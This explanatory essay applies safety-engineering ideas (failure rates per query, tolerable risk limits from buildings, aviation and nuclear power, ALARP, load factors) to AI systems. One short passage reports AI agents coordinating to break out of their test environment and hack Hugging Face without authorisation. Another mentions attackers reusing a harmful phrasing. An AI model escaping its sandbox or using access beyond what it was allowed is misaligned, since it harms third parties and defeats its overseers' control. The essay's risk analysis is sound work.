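# Engineering against low-probability harms from AI systems

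## Small probabilities, large numbers of uses, and why engineers are being asked about AI

Safety engineering deals with keeping accidents rare and arguing in advance that they will stay rare. It developed around bridges, aircraft, chemical works and nuclear reactors, where waiting to learn from failures is dangerous. Its tools include numerical limits on risk, safety margins, diagrams that trace how an accident could happen, backup equipment, testing and inspection. A growing number of people want to apply these tools to AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treats AI safety as part of this wider field and draws general lessons from airplanes and nuclear power plants.

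The idea reached the general press in October 2026, when David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and he thinks this stops working as AI grows more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants, using layers of backup and slow planning so that a single human mistake cannot lead to disaster. Robinson also named aviation as a model. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he is not a programmer. He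 wants government regulation. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from later that month, Akhil Bhardwaj puts more weight on what the companies could do by themselves. He calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another because if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may take that as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj argues that the nuclear industry had a similar problem and managed to regulate itself, but that government rules remain essential.

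Others think the comparison fails because engineers have grounds for trusting a reactor that nobody yet has for trusting an advanced AI model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear domain, mostly on weapons, and notes that critics often object to proposals based on the analogy because the two domains differ.

### Risk, and the unit behind a failure rate

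In engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a plane crash is therefore a much greater risk than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cut finger.

A failure rate is how often a system fails per unit of use. The unit may be an hour, a year or a demand (an occasion on which a protective device has to act). For a language model it is usually a query (one request to the model). The number has no meaning without the unit. A pump that runs day and night for a century runs for 876,000 hours. If its chance of failing is one in a million per hour, it has a 58% chance of failing at least once in that time. If its chance of failing is one in a million per year, the chance over the century is 0.01%. This is why regulators who set numerical limits on risk attach a unit to them.

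The same care applies to chatbots. At one failure per million queries, a person who sends ten queries a day has about a one in 270 chance of experiencing a failure each year. For an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, a rate per task or per hour of running would be more useful than a rate per query, because one request can set off hours of work and thousands of separate actions. Engineers can't infer that rate from how the same model behaves in short conversations.

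### How small chances accumulate

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and suppose the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. The system gets through one use safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* uses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. What remains is the chance of at least one failure:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

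The expected number of failures, meaning the average over many runs of *n* uses each, is *np*. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one failure is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so it depends almost entirely on the product *np*.

If a system handles a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected number of failures is *np* = 1. The chance of at least one failure is about 63%. About 37% of such runs would have no failures, and about 26% would have two or more.

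A million queries is a small number for a popular service. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The daily total is probably higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had passed a billion active users by July 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also found that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

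Even at 2.5 billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures daily, or one every 35 seconds. The probability of a day without any is a decimal point followed by more than a thousand zeros. Lower rates give the following:

| Failure rate per query | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2,500 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
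| One in a billion | 2.5 | 92% | Practically 100% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 60% |
| One in 100 trillion | 0.000025 | 0.0025% | 0.9% |

To have a 99% chance of getting through a year without a failure, a company would therefore need a failure rate of about one in 90 trillion queries. Whether it should aim for a rate that low depends on how harmful the failure is. A chatbot that gives the wrong train time 2,500 times a day annoys some travellers, but one that gives usable instructions for a weapon that often could cause many deaths.

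The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that failures are independent, which is often false. The expected number, *np*, is correct even when failures come in clusters. Suppose a faulty software update makes one query in a thousand fail on one day in a thousand, and nothing fails on other days. The average failure rate is still one in a million per query, and the expected number of failures is still 2,500 a day. But the chance of any failure on a given day is now 0.1%, where the formula would give practically 100%, and on the bad day 2.5 million queries fail.

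### Repeated failures and single catastrophes

"Low-probability harm" can mean a small failure that happens repeatedly because the number of uses is huge, such as a chatbot occasionally recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. The company can count such cases, estimate the rate, change the model and see whether the rate falls. Over billions of queries, the actual number of cases stays close to the expected number.

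It can also mean a catastrophe that may never happen, or may happen once. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay sceptical of AI doom, cites the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. No count of past cases supports this estimate, and none could correct it later. Humanity's survival would also be only weak evidence against it. If one forecaster gives extinction a chance of one in five and another gives it one in ten thousand, they give survival probabilities of 80% and 99.99%. Survival would therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.25.

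Averages can make these two sorts of harm look alike. Suppose one fault injures a single person about a thousand times a year, while another has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of injuring ten million people at once. Both average a thousand expected injuries a year, but the first causes roughly that number every year, while the second would cause none in 99 centuries out of 100. Engineers call the part of total risk that comes from rare, extreme events tail risk, and in Hendrycks's view any competent risk management has to consider it.

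Robinson objects to trial and error because the stakes of each failure rise with the capability of the system. Trial and error suits the dosing mistake, provided each case is bearable and someone learns from it, but it cannot suit a disaster after which nobody can try again. However, the methods he recommends from nuclear power were themselves developed partly through trial and error. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) describes the safe operation of today's reactors as the product of decades of work, including extensive trial and error across the industry, along with shared information, accredited operators and strong regulators. AI companies could use what the nuclear industry learned without repeating all its accidents, but only where the lessons apply to their own systems.

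### Chance and ignorance

A probability can describe variation in the world. A fair die lands on six about once in six throws, and a player can't predict which throw it will be, however long they study the die. A probability can also describe what someone does not know. If a friend has already thrown the die and covered it, the chance of a six is still one in six for the person guessing, although the result is fixed and they could learn it by looking. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic.

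Most practical questions about AI failures involve both luck and doubt about the true failure rate. Suppose engineers think it 90% likely that a model fails once in a billion queries, and 10% likely that it fails once in a million. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one failure is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 63%, or about 6.4%. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt about which rate is right. This doubt doesn't average out over many queries as luck does, because if the higher rate is the true one, it applies to every query. Evidence can reduce the doubt. For example, a million realistic test queries without a failure would lower the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 4%.

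Alexander's one-in-five estimate of extinction almost entirely reflects ignorance, because there is no set of comparable Earths from which to calculate a frequency. The figure expresses one person's confidence given the arguments, and another informed person can hold a very different one without making an arithmetic mistake.

### Why a language model's output is random

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 98%, with the rest spread over thousands of others. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same query can get different answers.

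The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a model almost always refuses a dangerous request, but begins its reply with "Sure" once in 10,000 times and then complies in one of every 100 of those cases, the harmful reply has a probability of one in a million each time someone sends that request. An operator can turn off the random draw so that the program always picks the most probable word. This makes the answer to any particular query more predictable, but people send an enormous variety of queries, and some of those may have a harmful reply as their most probable one.

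That variety also causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was tested in and those it meets in use. A failure rate measured in one mix of situations may not hold in another. For example, a model might fail once in ten million ordinary queries and once in ten thousand queries about medicine. If 1% of the test queries are medical, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million. If 20% of real queries are medical, the rate is about 20 in a million, eighteen times as high, even though the model hasn't changed. Such shifts are likely with a general-purpose chatbot because people keep finding new uses for it. OpenAI found that after six months its users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

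### Accidents and attacks

The failures discussed so far come from chance or unfamiliar situations. Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against such unintended harm, and "security" to mean protection against people who try to cause harm. The distinction greatly affects the probability of failure. Suppose that one phrasing in a million makes a model give out something dangerous. Ordinary users will come across it once in a million queries. An attacker who finds it will use it every time and pass it on to others, so for them the probability of failure is close to one. A low failure rate among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence that the model will withstand attack.

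Some recent incidents have been both accidents and break-ins. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated to break out of their test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not authorised the break-in, which was an accident on its part.

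## How small a probability is small enough

Every bridge, aircraft and reactor has some chance of failing, so the people who write safety standards have to decide how high a chance they will tolerate. In many fields they have settled on a number, ranging from one in ten to one in a billion, partly because the harms differ and partly because the probabilities are expressed in different units.

### Limits in established fields

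In the United States, the ASCE 7-22 standard sets the loads that buildings must withstand. Maguire, Bean and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* that it allows an ordinary building, such as a house or office, a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 a year. They estimate that if the US has perhaps 10,000 communities, snow should cause failures in about one of them every three years.

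This limit is for structures that give way gradually. The standard sets stricter limits for sudden failures, damage that spreads through a building, and buildings needed in an emergency. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects the full range, along with limits from other industries. The European equivalent, *EN 1990:2002* (BSI, 2002), gives its targets as a reliability index (how many standard deviations separate average strength from average load), which converts to a probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives limits for airliners.

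| Field | Event | Limit or goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US buildings (ASCE 7-22) | Gradual, contained failure of an ordinary building | 3 in 100,000 a year | Maguire and colleagues |
| US buildings (ASCE 7-22) | Sudden, spreading collapse of a hospital or similar building | 1 in 10 million a year | Zamalloa-Chion |
| European buildings (EN 1990:2002) | Structural failure in a home or office | 1.3 in a million a year | BSI |
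| European buildings (EN 1990:2002) | Structural failure in a concert hall or grandstand | 1 in 10 million a year | BSI |
| Airliners | Any one fault condition that could destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour | FAA |
| US nuclear reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 a year | Zamalloa-Chion |
| US nuclear reactors | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 a year | Zamalloa-Chion |
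| Electronic safety devices (IEC 61508) | Failure to act when needed | From 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 per demand, over four "integrity levels" | Zamalloa-Chion |
| Electronic safety devices (IEC 61508) | Dangerous failure of a device in constant use | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | Zamalloa-Chion |
| US federal dams | Failure that kills people downstream | Falls as the number of deaths rises | Zamalloa-Chion |

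The aviation limit of one in a billion per hour is closer to the building limit of 3 in 100,000 a year than it looks, because the units differ. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has a hundred potentially catastrophic fault conditions, each exactly at the aviation limit, its chance of a catastrophe is 3 in 10,000 a year. That is ten times what the American standard allows an ordinary building.

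The US Bureau of Reclamation's dam guidelines set the limit on a dam's yearly chance of failure according to how many people the failure would kill. Along most of the line on the Bureau's chart, expected deaths stay at about one per thousand years. A dam whose failure would kill ten people may therefore have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, while one whose failure would kill a thousand may have only a 1 in a million chance. Dutch flood planners also use a chart that relates frequency to deaths.

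American nuclear regulators hold that a plant should add less than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death or of fatal cancer. If the background chance of dying in an accident is 5 in 10,000 a year, for example, the plant may add at most 5 in 10 million. Their goals for core damage and radioactive releases derive from this policy. According to Zamalloa-Chion, the Russian and French goal for a large release is 1 in 10 million a year, a hundred times stricter than the American one.

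The European limit for an office is nominally 23 times stricter than the American one, but such differences don't translate directly into differences in safety. BSI calls its probabilities "notional", meaning that engineers use them to compare designs and set safety factors and should not read them as actual failure rates. These probabilities leave out human error, which has a large effect on how often structures fail.

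Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, checked how well the European design formulas meet their own target, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. Across 810 typical design cases, two of the three permitted formulas gave average failure probabilities around three times the target. Under the formula that came closest on average, individual cases ranged from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000. Yet after some twenty years of use, nobody had reported higher failure rates because of these formulas. The target has helped to produce safe buildings even though a particular building's calculated failure probability may be far from it.

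### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The aviation limit goes back to the design of Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA describes how Britain's aviation authority derived it:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems. A new aircraft should do no worse, so all such faults together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
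3. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this total was impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share. This made the limit 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion.

Only the first step used an accident rate, and that rate was accurate only to the nearest power of ten. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the figure of a hundred conditions was an assumption. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, all at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which was the rate from all causes combined before Concorde.

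The FAA has nevertheless kept the one-in-a-billion limit, because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service. It also applies other rules. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. A calculated probability below the limit is not enough if experience suggests that the condition can occur. The FAA does not ask for probabilities of pilot error, because it doesn't consider it feasible to calculate them.

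The limit is 100 times looser at each lower level of severity. It is 1 in 10 million per hour for faults that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and 1 in 100,000 per hour for those that could cause physical distress and possibly injuries.

Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that the European regulator plans to apply the limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over crowded areas. Air taxis have no long accident record of their own, and their number of catastrophic failure conditions may not be close to a hundred.

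An AI company could follow the same steps for a chatbot. Suppose it will tolerate ten serious injuries a year from bad answers. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that is one injury per 90 billion queries. If there are a hundred kinds of dangerous answer, each kind may cause one injury per 9 trillion queries. If only one dangerous answer in a thousand injures someone, the company can allow one answer of each kind per 9 billion queries. All of these inputs except the traffic are invented, but a company could replace most of them with data from complaints, medical reports and tests. It could not do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the first step requires an accident rate.

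### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator that meets a limit may still be able to make its plant safer at little cost. British law therefore requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine, established that an employer may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

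Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines this cost test with fixed limits. It regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below about 1 in a million, it generally asks for no further action. The cost test matters most between these levels.

Suppose a tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exploding and killing ten people, and a new valve would cut that chance by 90%. The valve would prevent 0.0009 expected deaths a year, or 0.027 over 30 years. If the government values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £54,000. If the valve costs £40,000, the operator should clearly install it. At £100,000 the operator probably still should, because a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It could reasonably refuse to pay £1 million, which is more than 18 times the benefit.

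Structural engineers use costs differently, to choose the target itself. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Target Reliability* derives failure targets from cost-benefit analysis and varies them with the relative cost of making a structure safer. Sometimes that cost is small. Maguire and colleagues calculated that when ASCE 7-22 raised Baltimore's factored ground snow load from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot, the total cost of two sample metal buildings rose by about 1%. Earthquake protection generally costs more, which may help explain why its limit is looser. According to ideCAD's *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, the previous American standard accepted a 1% chance of collapse in an earthquake over 50 years in most places. That is about 2 in 10,000 a year, nearly seven times the ASCE 7-22 limit for gradual failures from other causes.

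### Compton's limit and the risk of extinction

The best-known attempt to set a limit on the risk of human extinction dates from the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of this was higher than 3 in a million. The figure comes from an interview he gave to the writer Pearl Buck, published in 1959, so hindsight may have influenced it.

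*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, compares Compton's limit with estimates of the risk from AI. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI smarter than humans. The article gives the personal view of an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. The engineer writes that the highest risk managers at a well-run refinery routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. That is close to an average American's annual chance of dying in a car crash.

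For AI, the engineer uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would divide the risk by 10 or 100, and that massive investment in research on controlling AI would divide it by a further 10. In the best case, the two measures would reduce 5% to 1 in 20,000, which is still 17 times Compton's limit.

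In the survey, the research group AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so someone who expects humans to survive but lose control of their future could give a high answer. The median was 5%. Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the wording, or chance differences between the groups, must have affected the answers.

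Refinery limits apply to one source of risk in one year, while the survey question covered the entire field of AI and set no time limit. Spread evenly over 50 years, the 5% would be about 0.1% a year, or 1 in 10,000 for each developer if divided equally among ten. That matches the refinery limit for the death of one person, but the 5% refers to the death or permanent disempowerment of everyone.

Compton's limit looks permissive by the guideline used for dams, which is one expected death per thousand years. In 1945 about 2.3 billion people were alive, so a 3 in a million chance of killing them all comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. If the dam guideline applied to a disaster that killed today's 8 billion people, the limit would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year. The Bureau of Reclamation never meant this guideline for such cases, and no calculation about a new technology could be trusted to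 that precision.

### What AI developers estimate and disclose

Engineers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Residual risk is the danger people are still accepting. The MIRI engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk by December 2025.

AI companies have mostly described the probability of severe harm in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, Anthropic called the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". People outside Anthropic can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people,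 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and it gives no probability for that. Aviation also uses verbal categories, but the FAA gives each a range. A manufacturer that calls a fault "extremely remote" is committing itself to a probability between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The European Union has gone furthest in asking for estimates. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most advanced models, signatories must model how each large-scale risk could lead to harm and estimate its probability and severity. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that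 experts do not agree on what they are. Established methods work best when engineers can list the possible failures in advance. Engineers can largely do this for a nuclear reactor, but a model that people use for almost anything can fail in ways nobody has listed.

The Code also requires a company to define measurable levels of risk for each danger, normally based on what its model can do, and to explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It can express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or as ranges of probability. The Code sets no maximum probability for any harm, so each company in effect proposes its own.

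### Are these comparisons fair?

Comparing AI's risk with Compton's limit leaves out the benefits of AI, as the MIRI engineer acknowledges. These benefits matter more when the risk is smaller. Suppose advanced AI would save ten million lives a year. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so a delay that removed this risk would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lasted less than 40 years. At Compton's limit of 3 in a million, the risk amounts to 24,000 expected deaths, fewer than a one-day delay would cause. A person who cares only about people alive today could therefore reasonably find Compton's limit too strict and still refuse a 5% risk. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would favour a stricter limit.

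Extinction also has no observable frequency, but that doesn't rule out a limit on its risk, because engineers often set limits on events they never expect to see. American snow records go back well under 150 years, and in many places under 50, so engineers have to extrapolate to estimate the chance of a roof failure expected once in 30,000 years. Maguire and colleagues describe how the designers of the new snow maps fitted statistical curves to measurements from nearly 8,000 places. If the curves were badly wrong, too many roofs would collapse somewhere in the country, and engineers would notice. Nobody could check an estimate of extinction risk in this way.

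The survey figures are also only opinions, and the respondents' inconsistent answers are a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement. Still, that estimate would have to be about 17,000 times too high for the risk to meet Compton's threshold of 3 in a million. Someone who thinks the risk is either 5% or zero would have to be 99.994% sure that it is zero to bring their overall estimate down that far, and few people have arguments strong enough for that. However, the same reasoning could make almost any frightening story look like an intolerable risk, so risk assessors consider only credible scenarios. At a refinery, they count an exploding reactor as credible but not a meteor strike. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether extinction is a credible scenario, and a survey can't settle that.

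The ALARP test has the same problem, because its result depends on the risk estimate. If the estimated risk of extinction is 5% and each life is valued at £2 million, a safeguard that removed one millionth of the risk would be worth £800 million, so a company would have to adopt almost anything that helped. If the company put the risk at one in a billion, removing it entirely would be worth only £16 million. A developer that makes its own estimate therefore largely decides how much it must spend on safety.

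This matters more because the people who would bear the risk are mostly outside the company. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and the MIRI engineer puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. But astronauts know the danger and choose to go, and regulators usually give more protection to people who have not made such a choice. The American rules for commercial rocket launches, as listed by Zamalloa-Chion, cap the risk to the most exposed member of the public at 1 in a million per launch and allow ten times as much for operations personnel. By that principle, AI companies should face stricter limits on risks to the public than on risks their own staff have agreed to take.

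A government could set such a limit, but companies would then have a strong incentive to produce estimates that met it. Zamalloa-Chion wants much more caution about AI but opposes rules that ask for "fake low probabilities", fearing that AI companies would make clever arguments that the chance of doom is one in 10 billion.

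## Safety margins: how building design turns uncertainty into a small failure probability

An engineer who designs an ordinary American office building has to keep its chance of failure near 3 in 100,000 a year, but rarely calculates that chance. Instead, the engineer uses margins from a building code to make the building stronger than it should need to be. The people who wrote the code calculated the probabilities years earlier, for typical buildings.

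### Load, strength and the reliability index

A beam fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Nobody knows either figure exactly in advance, because steel varies from batch to batch, formulas for strength are approximate, and a future tenant may fill the room with bookshelves. *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a 1981 paper by Galambos on designing steel structures, defines strength as the load at which a beam reaches a stated limit of usefulness, such as buckling, so a beam can fail without collapsing.

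Engineers describe each uncertain quantity by its average and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the average. The reliability index, written β, compares the gap between average strength and average load with the combined spread of the two:

β = (average strength − average load) / √(strength deviation² + load deviation²)

The formula assumes that strength and load vary independently. If both also follow a normal distribution, the probability of failure is the area under the bell curve more than β standard deviations below the average, written Φ(−β). JCSS's *Reliability* instead defines the index from the failure probability, so engineers can quote an index for any structure whose failure probability they have calculated.

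Suppose a beam can carry 500 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The heaviest load on it during its lifetime averages 250, with a standard deviation of 37.5. The gap between the averages is 250 and the combined deviation is √(50² + 37.5²) = 62.5, so the reliability index, their ratio, is 4. The chance of failure is about 3 in 100,000. If the average heaviest load rises by 10%, to 275, the index falls to 3.6 and failure becomes five times as likely.

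| Average strength (deviation) | Average load (deviation) | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50) | 250 (37.5) | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 500 (50) | 275 (37.5) | 3.6 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 500 (40) | 250 (37.5) | 4.6 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 500 (75) | 250 (37.5) | 3.0 | 1 in 700 |

In three of these four cases the beam is on average exactly twice as strong as it needs to be, yet the chance of failure varies more than 500-fold. A steelmaker that reduces the variation between batches can therefore make beams safer without making them stronger on average.

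An index also applies to a specific period of time. Maguire and colleagues give 3.0 as the index behind the American limit of 3 in 100,000 a year. On the bell curve, 3.0 corresponds to a chance of about 1.3 in 1,000 over 50 years, and dividing by 50 gives the yearly figure. BSI lists the European target for an ordinary building as 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years.

The bell curve is an assumption, and it matters most far from the average, where engineers have the least data. For the largest wind and floor loads in a building's lifetime, Galambos lists a different curve, the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail, so extreme loads are more likely. If the load on the first beam in the table follows a Gumbel distribution with the same average and deviation, the formula still gives an index of 4, but the chance of failure is about 47 in 100,000, about fifteen times higher than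 with a bell curve. BSI accepts that such curves would suit variable loads better than the bell curves used for simplicity in setting its targets.

### How code writers do the calculation in advance

Few designers have the data to work out an index for every beam. Code writers can turn a target index into two multipliers instead. In the example, strength contributes 50/62.5 = 0.8 of the combined deviation and load contributes 37.5/62.5 = 0.6. (These weights add up to more than 1 because it is their squares that add up to 1.) Multiplying each weight by the target index of 4 gives a pessimistic value for each quantity:

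- The design strength is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 deviations below average, or 500 − 3.2 × 50 = 340.
- The design load is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 deviations above average, or 250 + 2.4 × 37.5 = 340.

The two values are equal because this beam meets the target exactly. A code could therefore require designers to multiply the average load by 1.36 and the average strength by 0.68, then check that the adjusted strength is at least as large as the adjusted load. A designer who did this for similar beams would reach an index of about 4 without having to calculate it. BSI recommends fixed weights of 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load across a wide range of structures, which is slightly cautious.

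Real codes apply the multipliers to standard published loads and strengths instead of averages, and they use a separate one for each kind of load. The American rule that Galambos describes for a steel beam under its ordinary loads is:

0.85 × nominal strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

The dead load is the weight of the building itself, and the live load is the people and furniture. If each is 100, the right-hand side is 280, so the beam needs a nominal strength of at least 280/0.85 = 329. The live load has the larger factor because it is harder to predict. For columns, the draft rules of the time used 0.75 instead of 0.85 because column theory was less accurate than beam theory.

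Before this method, American codes mostly used a single factor of safety. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history from the US standards agency, gives the example of a steel frame whose stresses had to stay below 60% of the level at which steel yields, a safety factor of 5/3. Committees had chosen this factor by judgement and experience, and "no one knew what the risk of failure was".

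In 1979 Galambos and three other engineers set out to replace such factors. They calculated the index that existing codes produced, found that it was typically about 3.0 for gravity loads and 2.5 when wind was included, and adopted those values as targets. Their use of probabilities was new, but they took the overall level of safety from existing practice rather than starting from how safe buildings ought to be.

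The new rules made reliability more consistent. Galambos works through the design of a steel beam with two 28-foot spans. One part of the 1978 steel rules led to a beam with a reliability index of 5.6, while another part led to 3.5, as did the new rules. Assuming a bell curve, the 5.6 beam is more than ten thousand times less likely to fail than the 1978 beam with an index of 3.5, and it uses about a quarter more steel.

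Code writers also use return periods to build a probability into a number that designers can look up. American designers used to take the snow load that a place exceeds once in 50 years on average and multiply it by 1.6. A building that stands for 50 years has a 64% chance of experiencing a load that large. Most of the margin came from the factor of 1.6, which Maguire and colleagues trace to average snow patterns at eight locations.

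Applying the same factor of 1.6 nationwide gave roofs less protection in Baltimore than in Minneapolis. Minneapolis has moderately heavy snow most winters, and its worst winters are not enormously worse than its usual ones. In Baltimore, snow generally melts between storms, but an unusually cold winter with several big storms could leave far more than normal. The current standard calculates loads separately for each place and includes the margin in them, so designers multiply them by 1.0. The return period of these loads now varies from place to place, as needed to give the right failure probability.

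### Calculated and actual failure rates

The probabilities behind these factors cover variable loads, variable materials and approximate formulas, but not gross errors, such as an engineer forgetting a load or a builder omitting half the reinforcement. Love (2011) cites research by Matousek and Schneider, who found in 1976 that gross errors can account for 80 to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and similar structures. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* likewise attributes most failures to mistakes in design and construction, and few to extreme loads or weak materials.

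*Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) found that real buildings fail less often, on average, than calculations suggest. Excluding earthquakes and floods, the median calculated failure probability in the sample was about 11 in a million a year, while buildings around the world collapsed at a rate of about 3.3 in a million a year. The calculated figures ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion, and the sample was not representative of the world's buildings.

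The calculated figure is higher partly because the calculations count a building as failed when one part exceeds its limit, which often doesn't bring the building down. Designers also tend to make cautious assumptions. If 80 to 90% of the observed collapses came from gross errors, collapses from other causes would occur at a rate of only 0.3 to 0.7 in a million a year, about 16 to 32 times lower than calculated. This estimate is rough because the share of errors and the collapse rate come from different sets of buildings. But it suggests that margins protect very well against the uncertainties they were meant for, and that most of the remaining danger comes from other sources.

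Margins also absorb some mistakes. A beam designed to carry twice the estimated load will hold even if the engineer underestimated the load by a third. Margins offer less protection when the mistake removes the margin itself. Proske and Schmid also found high collapse rates in several developing countries, which people often blame on human error and poor training. If that is right, Proske and Schmid argue, safety codes that assume competent work apply only partly in those countries.

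### The Citicorp tower

The best-known example of an error in a finished building is the 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan, completed in 1977. It stands on four nine-storey columns, one at the middle of each side rather than at the corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. In 1978 a student's question led the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to recalculate how the tower would respond to wind blowing towards a corner. The city's code required him to consider only wind blowing straight at a face. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) made the story public.

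He found that a corner wind would increase the force in some of the diagonal braces by 40%. He had also recently learned that the joints in these braces were bolted, not welded as he had specified. His New York office had accepted the change at the steel company's request. Bolts were a normal choice. They had to resist only the difference between the wind force pulling the joint apart and the building's weight pressing it together. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the wind force rises by 40%, to 140, the bolts carry 65, which is the 160% increase Morgenstern reports.

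Standard formulas for joints in columns include a safety margin for this reason. LeMessurier's team had classed the braces as trusses, which were exempt from the margin, so the joints in the braces were built without it.

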